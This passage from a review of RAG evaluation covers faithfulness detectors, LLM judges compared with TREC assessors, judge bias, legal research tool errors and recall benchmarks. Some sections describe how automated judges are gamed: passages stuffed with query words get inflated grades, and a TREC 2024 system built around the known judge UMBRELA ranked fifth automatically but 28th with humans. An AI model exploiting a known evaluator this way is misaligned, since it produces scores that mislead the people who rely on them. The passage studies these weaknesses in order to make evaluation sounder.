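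The classifier's mistakes can also change how models rank. Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of the ten models in FaithBench with a ranking based on human labels. FaithJudge put six of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, while Vectara's original leaderboard got 16 wrong. That comparison predates the new articles and HHEM-2.3, and Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard includes no similar check against human labels. A ten-point gap between two models may be real, but it could also partly reflect how HHEM responds to their writing styles.

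### Hedged and conflicting evidence

Yu and colleagues describe two recurring mistakes by their detector, RT4CHART. It can overlook a change in certainty, and it can reject a faithful answer when the retrieved passages conflict.

RT4CHART first prompts a model, without access to the retrieved text, to split each sentence of the answer into claims and keep words that express doubt, time or quantity. RT4CHART then compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence blocks of the retrieved text. If any block contradicts the claim, the provisional verdict is "contradicted", even if another block supports it. Finally, the model checks the claim against the whole retrieved text and confirms or changes the verdict. One contradicted or unsupported claim is enough to flag the answer.

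In the last step, the model reads the full text, so it can combine evidence from different places. In one example, the claim is that verified new users can extend a free trial by seven days. One sentence in the source limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. No single block contains all three sentences, so the claim looks unsupported until this step. On the 408 rechecked answers, the step raised recall from 66 to 72 per cent, but it did not improve F1 on the larger relabelled set.

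A checker that reads the full text can still miss a change in certainty. Suppose the shop's page reads, "We may refund delivery charges", and the system's answer to a customer is, "We will refund your delivery charge." The page doesn't promise a refund, but RT4CHART can treat such statements as equivalent because their subject matter overlaps.

People also miss inferences presented as facts, which made up 621 of the 3,540 errors that Yu and colleagues added to the RAGTruth labels. One source discussed whether a university fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and noted that it would have to establish damages. The model's output included the claim that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm".

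Conflicting sources cause the opposite problem, where a faithful answer is rejected. If the shop's current page allows 30 days for returns and an old page allows 14, an answer of 30 days is faithful to the current page but contradicts the old one. RT4CHART would first label the answer "contradicted", because contradiction outranks support, and the final reading may not correct the label. Yu and colleagues also saw faithful answers rejected because of repetition or small differences in wording between passages.

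Using a stronger model does not necessarily prevent these false alarms. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 on the larger set, recall rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the share of flagged answers that were unfaithful fell from 78 to 66 per cent. Another approach, suggested by the instructions for TRIVIA+'s annotators, is to consider the date and authority of each source when two conflict. A detector can do that only if the retrieval system passes on this information with the text.

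## Language models and people as judges of relevance and support

Two careful people can grade the same sentence differently, yet tests of faithfulness detectors usually treat human labels as correct. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's grades with people's on 10,907 pairs of a sentence and a source passage. The pairs come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides and trains the assessors.

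### Grading support in the TREC 2024 RAG Track

The study covers 45 systems submitted by research teams. They answered 36 questions from Bing's search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, and could cite up to 20 web passages for each sentence. To save money, assessors read only the first passage cited for a sentence, then chose one of three grades:

- Full support: the passage supports everything in the sentence.
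- Partial support: the passage supports some of the sentence but not all of it.
- No support: the passage supports none of it. A sentence without a citation gets this grade automatically.

A citation that fully supports its sentence earns 1 point, and one that partially supports it earns 0.5. Dividing the points by the number of graded citations gives weighted precision, and dividing them by the number of sentences gives weighted recall. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation. Its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, but its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. A system that cites sources only for its safest sentences therefore has lower recall.

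GPT-4o graded every pair. On 22 of the topics, people graded the pairs from scratch. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade first and could keep or change it.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs graded | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Person and GPT-4o gave the same grade | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" from people | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

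These kappas can be calculated from the published counts, though Thakur and colleagues do not report them. GPT-4o gave higher grades than people did when they graded from scratch, averaging 0.64 points per pair compared with their 0.53. Of the disagreements that the paper singles out, the most common, at 15 per cent of all pairs, was over sentences that GPT-4o graded as partly supported and the assessor graded as unsupported.

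### Why editing may inflate agreement

A person who is unsure between two grades may keep the one on the screen. The published figures fit this explanation, because agreement rose most for "partial support", where grading is hardest. People working from scratch agreed with a third of GPT-4o's "partial support" grades, while people editing its grades agreed with 59 per cent. For "full support", agreement rose only from 66 to 76 per cent.

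But agreement might also have risen because seeing a different grade made assessors look again and find lines they had missed, which would make the human grades better. The 14 topics used for editing may also have been easier than the other group of topics. To separate these effects, people would have to grade the same pairs with and without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and somebody would have to check the pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. Until then, 56 per cent is the better estimate of how often a person and GPT-4o independently reach the same grade.

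### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues also drew a random sample of 537 disagreements, about 15 per topic, and had another person grade them from scratch. On the topics that people had graded from scratch, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and with the NIST assessor 31 per cent of the time. On the edited topics, the figures were 52 and 37 per cent. Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

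The result covers only disagreements, but it also allows an estimate for all the pairs. When the assessor and GPT-4o gave the same grade, the independent judge must have agreed with both or with neither. Any difference therefore comes from the 44 per cent of pairs on which they disagreed:

$$0.44 \times (0.51 - 0.31) \approx 0.09$$

On the from-scratch topics, the independent judge would probably agree with GPT-4o about nine percentage points more often than with the NIST assessor. GPT-4o's advantage is real, but it depends on one person's standards. In the sample, GPT-4o and the second model described below gave "partial support" to about half the sentences, the NIST assessors gave "no support" to 47 per cent, and the independent judge gave "full support" to 50 per cent. A judge that generous will tend to agree with the more generous of two grades, which was usually GPT-4o's. The re-check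 therefore shows that the NIST grades are not a fixed standard of truth, but it can't establish that GPT-4o's grades are more accurate.

Some of the human grades were plainly wrong. One assessor gave "no support" to a sentence about Swift and Joe Jonas both being 19, although the passage lists both ages. Another sentence, about Swift dating Harry Styles, was graded "full support" although the passage did not support it, perhaps because the assessor already knew the story. GPT-4o also made mistakes, overlooking details at the end of long sentences and failing to distinguish police from security specialists.

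The team also gave the disagreements to a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose labels matched GPT-4o's even more closely. On the from-scratch topics, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. This adds little evidence that GPT-4o was right, because the second model used the same prompt and Kohli found, in a study of nine judges, that language models share many of their mistakes.

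### Ranking systems in 2024 and 2025

Two judges who often disagree about sentences can still agree about which systems are better. Researchers usually measure this with Kendall's tau. For $n$ systems without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both judges put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Thakur and colleagues report values above 0.79 for GPT-4o and the human assessors, which means that they agreed on the order of at least 89 per cent of the pairs. If GPT-4o is equally generous to every system, its generosity raises all the scores and leaves the ranking alone. Errors on single sentences also tend to cancel out when a score averages hundreds of them. But a user who wants to know whether one particular sentence is supported gets no benefit from this averaging.

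The following year's test replaced short questions with requests of two or three sentences, each covering several subjects. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports human results for 22 of the 105 requests. The model used to judge support was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. It again ranked systems much as the human assessors did, but differed from them more on individual requests.

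The 2025 track also compared human and language-model judgments of relevance. People graded passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of the request they addressed, and a group of five language models did the same. Of the 46 retrieval systems tested, both sets of grades put the same ten in the top ten, with the first two in the same order. Some of the others in the top ten changed places, including one that ranked fourth with the human grades and eighth with the models' grades.

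Agreement on single passages was much lower. Five research groups submitted their own automatic relevance grades, and even the best sets matched the human grade only 30 to 34 per cent of the time. The scale probably contributes to this, since a passage gets a 2 for addressing one part of the request and a 3 for addressing two. A judge who is slightly more lenient about what counts as addressing a part will grade many passages differently.

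A machine judge can also rank systems in the right order while scoring them all too high. Upadhyay and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each request, starting from a list written by models, and then check which of those facts each answer fully contained. Answers from the 20 systems that people checked contained about 25 per cent of the facts on average. When GPT-4.1 did the checking with the same lists, the average rose to 34 per cent, and every system's score went up. A company that required answers to contain 30 per cent of the essential facts could therefore accept a system using GPT-4.1's scores but reject it using people's.

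### Passages that contain the right words

Relevance labels from language models depart from human ones mostly in one direction. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, which people had graded from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The table gives the results for 2019, once with a simple choice between relevant and not relevant, and once with all four grades:

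| Model | Rated too high, two grades | Rated too high, four grades | Kappa, two grades | Kappa, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 62% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 54% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 47% | 0.42 | 0.22 |

With two grades, the models rated only 4 to 11 per cent of passages too low. With four grades, most errors were small, such as giving a 1 or a 2 to an irrelevant passage. Kappa counts these as complete disagreements, which partly explains the low values in the last column.

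The models' stated probabilities did not help identify these errors. Gemma's average confidence on the 2019 passages was 98.7 per cent when it correctly called a passage relevant and 98.9 per cent when it did so incorrectly. Sending Gemma's least confident decisions to a person would therefore not improve the results.

Yu and colleagues then tested what the models were responding to. They took passages that both people and the model had called irrelevant and added one of three kinds of sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first kind answered the question without using its words, by explaining that these orange fish get bigger throughout their lives. The second contained "goldfish" and "grow", but only as an example of words grouped together. The third was the query itself.

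When irrelevant passages began with the query, Gemma gave most of them the top grade of 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. Adding isolated query words raised grades less, and Qwen still gave most of those passages a 0. When the added sentence answered the question in different words, most models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. A passage that answers the question in one sentence and then discusses something else may not deserve the top grade, although the paper treats these lower grades as a failure to recognise meaning.

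Larger models can make the same mistake. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study in which Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words at random positions in irrelevant passages. To some degree, this led most of the models they tested to judge the passages relevant. When the only choices were relevant and irrelevant, the larger models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but with more grades, only the largest commercial models did.

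This weakness matters because website owners already stuff pages with popular search terms to attract visitors. A judge that overrates these pages would favour the retrieval systems that return them.

All four models also tended to lower their grades when Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened passages, and to raise them when it expanded passages with low grades. Yu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that Gemini itself judged to have the same meaning, but some of the shortened passages may still have lost a useful detail, which would make a lower grade fair.

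### Judging rankers that use language models

Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether language models acting as judges favour search systems that use a language model to reorder their results. They used the same 2019 and 2020 collections and reordered the top 100 passages found by BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula.

For comparison, they built an ideal ranker that sorts the passages by their human grades, and several worse versions of it with good and bad passages swapped. The scores below are for 2019 and use NDCG@10, which rises as better passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results:

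| Ranker | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Pairwise comparison by FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 |
| Pairwise comparison by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order according to people | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ideal order with the first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The ideal ranker scores far above every ranker that uses a language model when people judge the results, but below all of them when Gemini 1.5 Pro does. Balog and colleagues call this clear evidence of bias towards rankers based on language models.

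The ideal ranker has its own unfair advantage in this comparison, because it sorts passages by the human grades and the human column then scores it with those same grades. If some of the human grades are wrong, the ideal ranker repeats the errors and is still scored as correct. It loses that advantage when it is scored with Gemini's grades. Its drop from first place therefore shows that Gemini and the assessors disagree, but not how much of the disagreement is favouritism.

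Without the artificial rankers, the grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the human assessors agree well. The study's eight real rankers make 28 pairs, and the published scores based on the two sets of grades put 26 of those pairs in the same order for 2019 and 25 for 2020. The paper's low overall correlations of 0.08 and 0.14 come from mixing real and artificial rankers.

The remaining disagreements give slight evidence that models favour rankers that use models from their own family. In 2020, two of the three reversed pairs involved the ranker that uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Gemini 1.5 Pro moved from third place to first. Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades also put this ranker significantly ahead of the one using FLAN-UL2 in both years, while the human grades showed no significant difference. With only one example, this pattern could also be due to chance.

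Balog and colleagues found no sign that their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prefers text written by a language model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and the judge gave the new versions slightly lower grades, if anything. Any favouritism in this experiment therefore concerns how a system chooses documents rather than how the documents are worded.

### When the judge becomes part of the system

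The argument for machine labels is that they could rank systems much as human labels do, at a lower cost. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that one TREC track needs six contractors for two to four weeks, usually to judge results for a few dozen queries. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) says a large campaign can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. If a model puts nearly all the systems in the same order as human judges for a small fraction of that cost, researchers can test many more queries and system designs.

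Thomas and colleagues also object to treating every difference from human labels as a model error, since hired assessors are only guessing at what the searcher wanted. In earlier work at Bing, some of the same researchers found that a language model agreed with real searchers' labels more often than hired assessors did. Human evaluation has also misled researchers before. The tasks and relevance criteria in early TREC web tests did not represent how people use the web, which led several teams to conclude that links between pages did not help find relevant ones.

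Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that although a language model judge may have agreed with people in the past, this is not evidence about new systems. Developers find that a good judge is also a good component, since a model that can grade passages can also rank them. Reordering the results of several TREC 2024 systems with UMBRELA, a public judging prompt, improved those systems' scores from human judges, which gives other developers a good reason to do the same.

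But the judge was tested on systems that did not contain it. Once a system uses the judge to choose its results, a high score from that judge partly measures how closely the system's choices match the judge's ratings. If both overrate passages that repeat the query, the system will select those passages and the judge will score them highly. Dietz compares this to defining the top 20 results from BM25 as the relevant ones, which would give BM25 a perfect score without making it a perfect search engine.

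The best evidence comes from an experiment at TREC 2024. Clarke and Dietz knew that the organisers would use UMBRELA to grade relevance, so they submitted a system that used UMBRELA to order its results. Balog and colleagues report that the system ranked fifth in the automatic evaluation and 28th in the human evaluation. The high overall correlation between human and machine rankings did not reveal this gap, because one misplaced system among dozens barely changes Kendall's tau.

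That system was built to exploit a known judge, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The 2025 retrieval results are a partial test of ordinary use. Several of the leading systems used language models, yet the top ten systems were the same with either kind of grade. This suggests that using a language model in a system does not by itself make the evaluation fail. The risk is probably greatest when a system uses the same model and prompt as its judge, or trains on the judge's labels.

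Dietz also predicts that judges will have more trouble distinguishing the best systems as those systems learn to satisfy everything the judge would check. The paper suggests an experiment to test this but reports no results.

### Fresh human labels in each round

Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a machine judge:

- The judge is independent of the systems it grades.
- It answers narrow questions instead of giving one overall verdict.
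- It works from human material, such as a list of essential facts, that a model could not have guessed.
- People check it again in every round, using current systems.

The last condition matters most because it requires a person who has not yet given an opinion, which developers can't build into their systems. They can build in almost any other safeguard, including varied prompts and panels of several models.

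In Auto-Judge, which Farzi, Dietz and colleagues built, research teams submit automatic judges that grade the answers from current TREC systems before the human labels are available. The organisers can hide which team built each system, and they delay publishing the human results so that developers cannot train models on them. They plan to repeat the process with new topics and systems.

The first results show why a judge needs testing on each task. Farzi and colleagues used UMBRELA with two open models from 2024 to grade whole answers from the 2025 RAG track. Kendall's tau with the official ranking was about 0.5, so the rankings agreed on roughly three-quarters of the pairs. On a version of tau that gives more weight to the top places, the two models scored only 0.21 and 0.33.

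In DRAGUN, another 2025 track, systems write reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. A simple formula based on keywords and answer length had a tau of 0.53, compared with 0.40 and 0.43 for judges using the same two models and a prompt written for this task. At the top of the ranking, the formula did worse than the models, so it isn't a better judge for choosing a winner.

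A third track, RAGTIME, gave higher correlations, but they are weaker evidence because its official scores come from a program that uses a Llama model, and one of the judges under test also used Llama. On two of the main measures, that judge's ranking of systems was closer to the official ranking than the other judge's was, although it had done worse on the RAG track.

Fresh labels do not remove the problem that Thakur and colleagues found, since new assessors can also miss a line or use a stricter standard. At least some of the pairs in each round need grades from two people, so that the organisers can compare disagreements between the model and a person with disagreements between two people. Thomas and colleagues suggest another check that needs fewer labels, which is to damage a working system in a known way, such as by removing sources or adding documents on the wrong subject, and see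 whether the judge detects the change. This also measures how large a difference must be for the judge to detect it.

### Consistent judges that are also biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) measured judges on a larger scale, with about 541,000 decisions from 21 language models, including several released in 2026. The judges compared two replies to the same prompt, which is not a retrieval task. The benchmarks covered chatbot conversations (MT-Bench), correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding (JudgeBench), and general preferences (RewardBench).

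On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, raw agreement exceeded kappa by between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but that cannot be the whole explanation. With three possible verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie), they put chance agreement at about a third. If a judge agreed with people 85 per cent of the time on all the cases, its kappa would be

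$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

The published kappa for the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is 0.51. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.51 implies agreement of about 67 per cent over all the cases. About half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa would then come from leaving out the ties, and the rest from correcting for chance.

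*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge for the DRAGUN track that agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time when checking answers, with a kappa of 0.50. Those figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement of about 73 per cent, so raw agreement is as poor a guide in retrieval as it was in the audit of SynCA.

Norman and colleagues also measured consistency by running each comparison three to five times, and position bias by swapping the order of the two replies. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency on MT-Bench, but its choices between the first and second position were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Swapping the replies changed its verdict in 19 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for consistency, with a bias of 12.5 points. Repeating the same comparison can't expose this kind of bias, because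 a judge that always picked the first reply would be perfectly consistent.

Some language models show little position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistency score of 0.958 and a position bias of only 0.4 points. Yu and colleagues found a much more serious bias when they asked their small models to choose between two passages. Depending on the model and the year, 24 to 45 per cent of the choices changed when the passages swapped places. When a model made the same choice in both orders, it was right 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Asking in both orders and setting aside contradictory answers is therefore an easy safeguard for paired comparisons, but it leaves many pairs undecided and doesn't help a judge that grades one passage at a time.

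Other results may not hold across tasks. The 21 judges showed almost no preference for longer replies, but the small models in Yu's study gave lower grades to shortened passages. Even within Norman's study, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

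## Supported answers that are still wrong, off the question or incomplete

Support checks compare an answer with the text a system retrieved. Even a perfect check would pass a claim copied from an outdated page or from another state's law, and it could not detect that the search had missed a document. Some of the best-documented examples come from legal research, where a court opinion can be genuine and accurately quoted but still not be the law.

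### Real cases that do not govern the question

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three legal research products that use RAG. One was Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, which was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The other two were Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. The team publicly registered its 202 questions before the tests, so that nobody could choose questions by their results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false assumption.

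The researchers graded every answer by hand for correctness and groundedness. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information. A correct answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support the point or did not apply to it. Both incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations. Responses that declined to answer the question or gave no citation for their main points counted as incomplete. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers, and agreement with the first grades had a kappa of 0.77.

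Groundedness in this sense is stricter than faithfulness. An answer that accurately reports a Texas case in response to a question about Ohio law would pass a faithfulness check, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
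| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other three. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate only because it seldom gave a complete answer. It searches Thomson Reuters' own practice guides instead of cases and statutes. Westlaw had more chances to include a false statement because it wrote the longest answers, about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

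One answer from Lexis+ AI stated that police may search a car for identity documents if the driver cannot produce any. It attributed this rule to a California case, *Arturo D.*, but also cited *People v. Lopez*, the later case that overturned it. An opinion that overturns an earlier case usually explains the old rule first, so a passage from *Lopez* could closely support the answer. A lawyer who followed the link would find a real opinion on the right subject, and would have to read on to learn that the rule no longer applies. In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the judgment that had struck it down.

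The products list the documents they retrieve, so the team could look for likely causes. Sources that did not apply contributed to 38 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23 per cent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as reporting the opposite of what a court decided, contributed to 28 per cent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 per cent of Westlaw's. A faithfulness check could catch many of these errors, so it would probably have helped Westlaw more.

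Westlaw also repeated rules from overturned cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard leaves the error in the answer and removes the reader's best clue to it.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't represent everyday legal work, but they contradict the claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

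### Legal tools since the audit

LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the tests, and later research does not report a comparable error rate for it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys studies of legal AI and finds that they measure different tasks, including errors in research products, law professors' preferences and citation checking. Each study covers particular tools at one point in time, so together they do not show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved since 2024.

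The same kind of error still occurs. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that the AI tools from both companies often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. One answer cited a case on whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity but misreported its contents. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court examined filings that relied on a Westlaw AI tool, and the person who wrote them admitted they had not checked the tool's claims.

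*Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This count is a poor measure of the legal research products because it grows as more people use AI, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that most known incidents came from consumer chatbots.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must be real and must also fit the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. A checker that receives only the quoted passage cannot test most of this. It would also need the court and date of the cited case and a record of how later courts treated it.

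### Text that does not contain the answer

Retrieved text can concern the right subject and still lack the answer, like the returns page that did not mention sale items. Joren and colleagues tested whether a model can recognise this. People read 115 questions, each paired with a retrieved text, and labelled the text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, without using the reference answers or any model's reply. Many of the insufficient texts named the right person or thing but left out the fact needed for the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 107 of the 115 labels. It wrongly judged four texts sufficient and four insufficient. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched only 93 labels.

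The team then had five models answer the questions. The first three columns of figures cover the 52 cases with insufficient text:

| Model | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong | Wrong when the text was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
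| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

The models answered between 27 and 50 per cent of the insufficient cases, and most of those answers were wrong. The models date from 2024 and a single case changes a model's rate by about two percentage points, so their ranking means little. Retrieval can also make a model less likely to decline a question. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without retrieved text and 52 per cent with it.

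Withholding every answer based on insufficient text can discard more right answers than wrong ones. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, Gemini labelled the text insufficient in 55.4 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o answered 61.4 per cent of those correctly. For every 1,000 questions, the rule would remove about 340 right answers and at most 214 wrong ones. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. For others, the text supplied one fact and the model supplied the rest from its training.

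Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate and withheld the answers with the lowest combined scores. On HotpotQA, another set of such questions, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by more than five points over using confidence alone, at about 70 per cent coverage. Gemma 27B gained more than ten points at the strictest settings. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18 per cent of questions right, the label did not improve selective accuracy.

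Training a model to decline was less successful. The team trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced one answer in five. After training, it declined about 2 per cent of Musique questions or fewer, down from 12 per cent, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59 to about 75 per cent.

### Text that is false or out of date

A page can contain a clear answer that is false. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe FRANQ, a method that estimates whether a claim is true, not just whether the retrieved text supports it. If $F$ means that the claim is faithful to the text, then

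$$P(\text{true}) = P(F)\,P(\text{true} \mid F) + (1 - P(F))\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{not } F)$$

The classifier AlignScore estimates $P(F)$, the probability that a claim is faithful to the retrieved text. For claims in long answers, FRANQ estimates $P(\text{true} \mid F)$ from the probability the language model gave the claim's words when it had that text. For $P(\text{true} \mid \text{not } F)$, FRANQ recalculates this probability without the text, because an unfaithful claim presumably came from what the model learned in training. For short answers, FRANQ samples several replies and measures how much they agree. The main version uses labelled examples to adjust the two estimates of truth separately.

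Suppose a claim has a 0.9 probability of being faithful. If it is faithful, it has a 0.8 probability of being true; if not, the probability is 0.3. FRANQ estimates the overall probability that the claim is true as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75.

To test the method on long answers, the team had four small open models answer 76 questions and labelled each claim for faithfulness and truth. Of the 1,782 claims by Llama 3B, 63 per cent were unfaithful but only 6 per cent were false. A high share of unfaithful claims was expected, because the prompt had asked for an equal mix of retrieved facts and the model's own knowledge. At least 86 per cent of the unfaithful claims were true, so using a faithfulness check to find falsehoods would produce mostly false alarms.

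FRANQ ranked false claims better than AlignScore did alone, but neither did well. The score is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are false, across all possible thresholds. A random order would score about 0.06. On Llama 3B's claims, FRANQ scored 0.140 and AlignScore 0.075. On Llama 8B's claims, a simpler measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.102 and FRANQ 0.081.

The labels are also uncertain. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims, and people rechecked only those it had not labelled true. In a sample, about one in ten of its "true" labels was wrong. At that rate, about 140 of the roughly 1,420 Llama 3B claims that nobody rechecked would be mislabelled, more than the 103 or so claims labelled false.

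In the most relevant experiment, GPT-4o falsified half of the passages retrieved for short factual questions by changing details such as dates, people and places. Fadeeva and colleagues then measured how well each method chose which of Llama 3B's answers to withhold, where 1 is a perfect choice and 0 is no better than chance. Withholding the answers that AlignScore rated least faithful to the passages scored −0.03, so it was no better than chance. FRANQ scored 0.48, but the team had changed it for this test to rely on the model's own knowledge even for faithful claims, and using that knowledge alone scored 0.41. A company would not know in advance that half its pages were false, or that it should make this change.

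On the same kinds of questions with the original passages, FRANQ barely beat existing measures of uncertainty. Its average ranking score for Llama 3B was 0.631, compared with 0.629 for the best existing measure.

A model can use its own knowledge to catch a false date for a famous battle, but not an outdated page about a company's returns policy, because the new policy probably wasn't in its training data. If the change is recent, the model's knowledge may be older than the page. The company would have to check the date of the page's last update and whether another page has replaced it.

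### Eight correct results out of twenty

Suppose the shop owner asks for every customer message that reports a broken zip. Of the shop's 1,000 messages, 20 do, and the system returns eight of them. The owner opens all eight and finds that each one does report a broken zip. Precision is therefore perfect, but recall is low because the system missed 12 of the 20:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{8}{8} = 1 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.4$$

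Inspecting the eight messages cannot reveal the other 12. If the system also writes, "Eight customers reported a broken zip", the retrieved messages support that sentence too.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* describes AI surveys of the law in all fifty American states, which legal publishers market as a way to find everything on a topic and lower the risk of missing a provision.

### Benchmarks that count what is missing

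*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 tasks that each require a complete table of facts from the web. One asks for the date, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, which comes to 533 rows. In a sample of the tasks, people took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages.

The best system in the original study completed 5.1 per cent of the tables without an error, and its recall was well below its precision. Ten people working alone, with any tools they liked, completed 20 per cent of a sample of 20 tasks. Perfection is a harsh standard for such large tables. A system that got each cell right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 500-cell table without an error less than 1 per cent of the time.

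Newer models find far more of the facts. OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, publishes results on its page *WideSearch* (2026). The highest score there for single cells, from August 2026, is 84.0 per cent, by GPT-5.6 Sol with a search service from Perplexity, compared with a best average of 62.2 per cent in the original study. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 21 of 100 tables. OpenRouter's models read only excerpts from search results, so systems that open whole pages may do better. In one of OpenRouter's example runs, the system had to list the abortion clinics near an address in Fresno, California. It returned a table with three of the six clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them.

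A newer benchmark uses closed collections, which lets researchers measure recall exactly. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, took ten collections of between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, in which about 5 per cent of the documents match the request. The tasks include finding medical papers that report a particular drug reaction and legal passages that rely on a particular case. Each system could search files and write its own programs. The table gives averages over 100 runs on random halves of the collections:

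| System | Precision | Recall | Text processed, as a multiple of the collection | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading every document | 43.5% | 80.8% | 1.61 | $29 |

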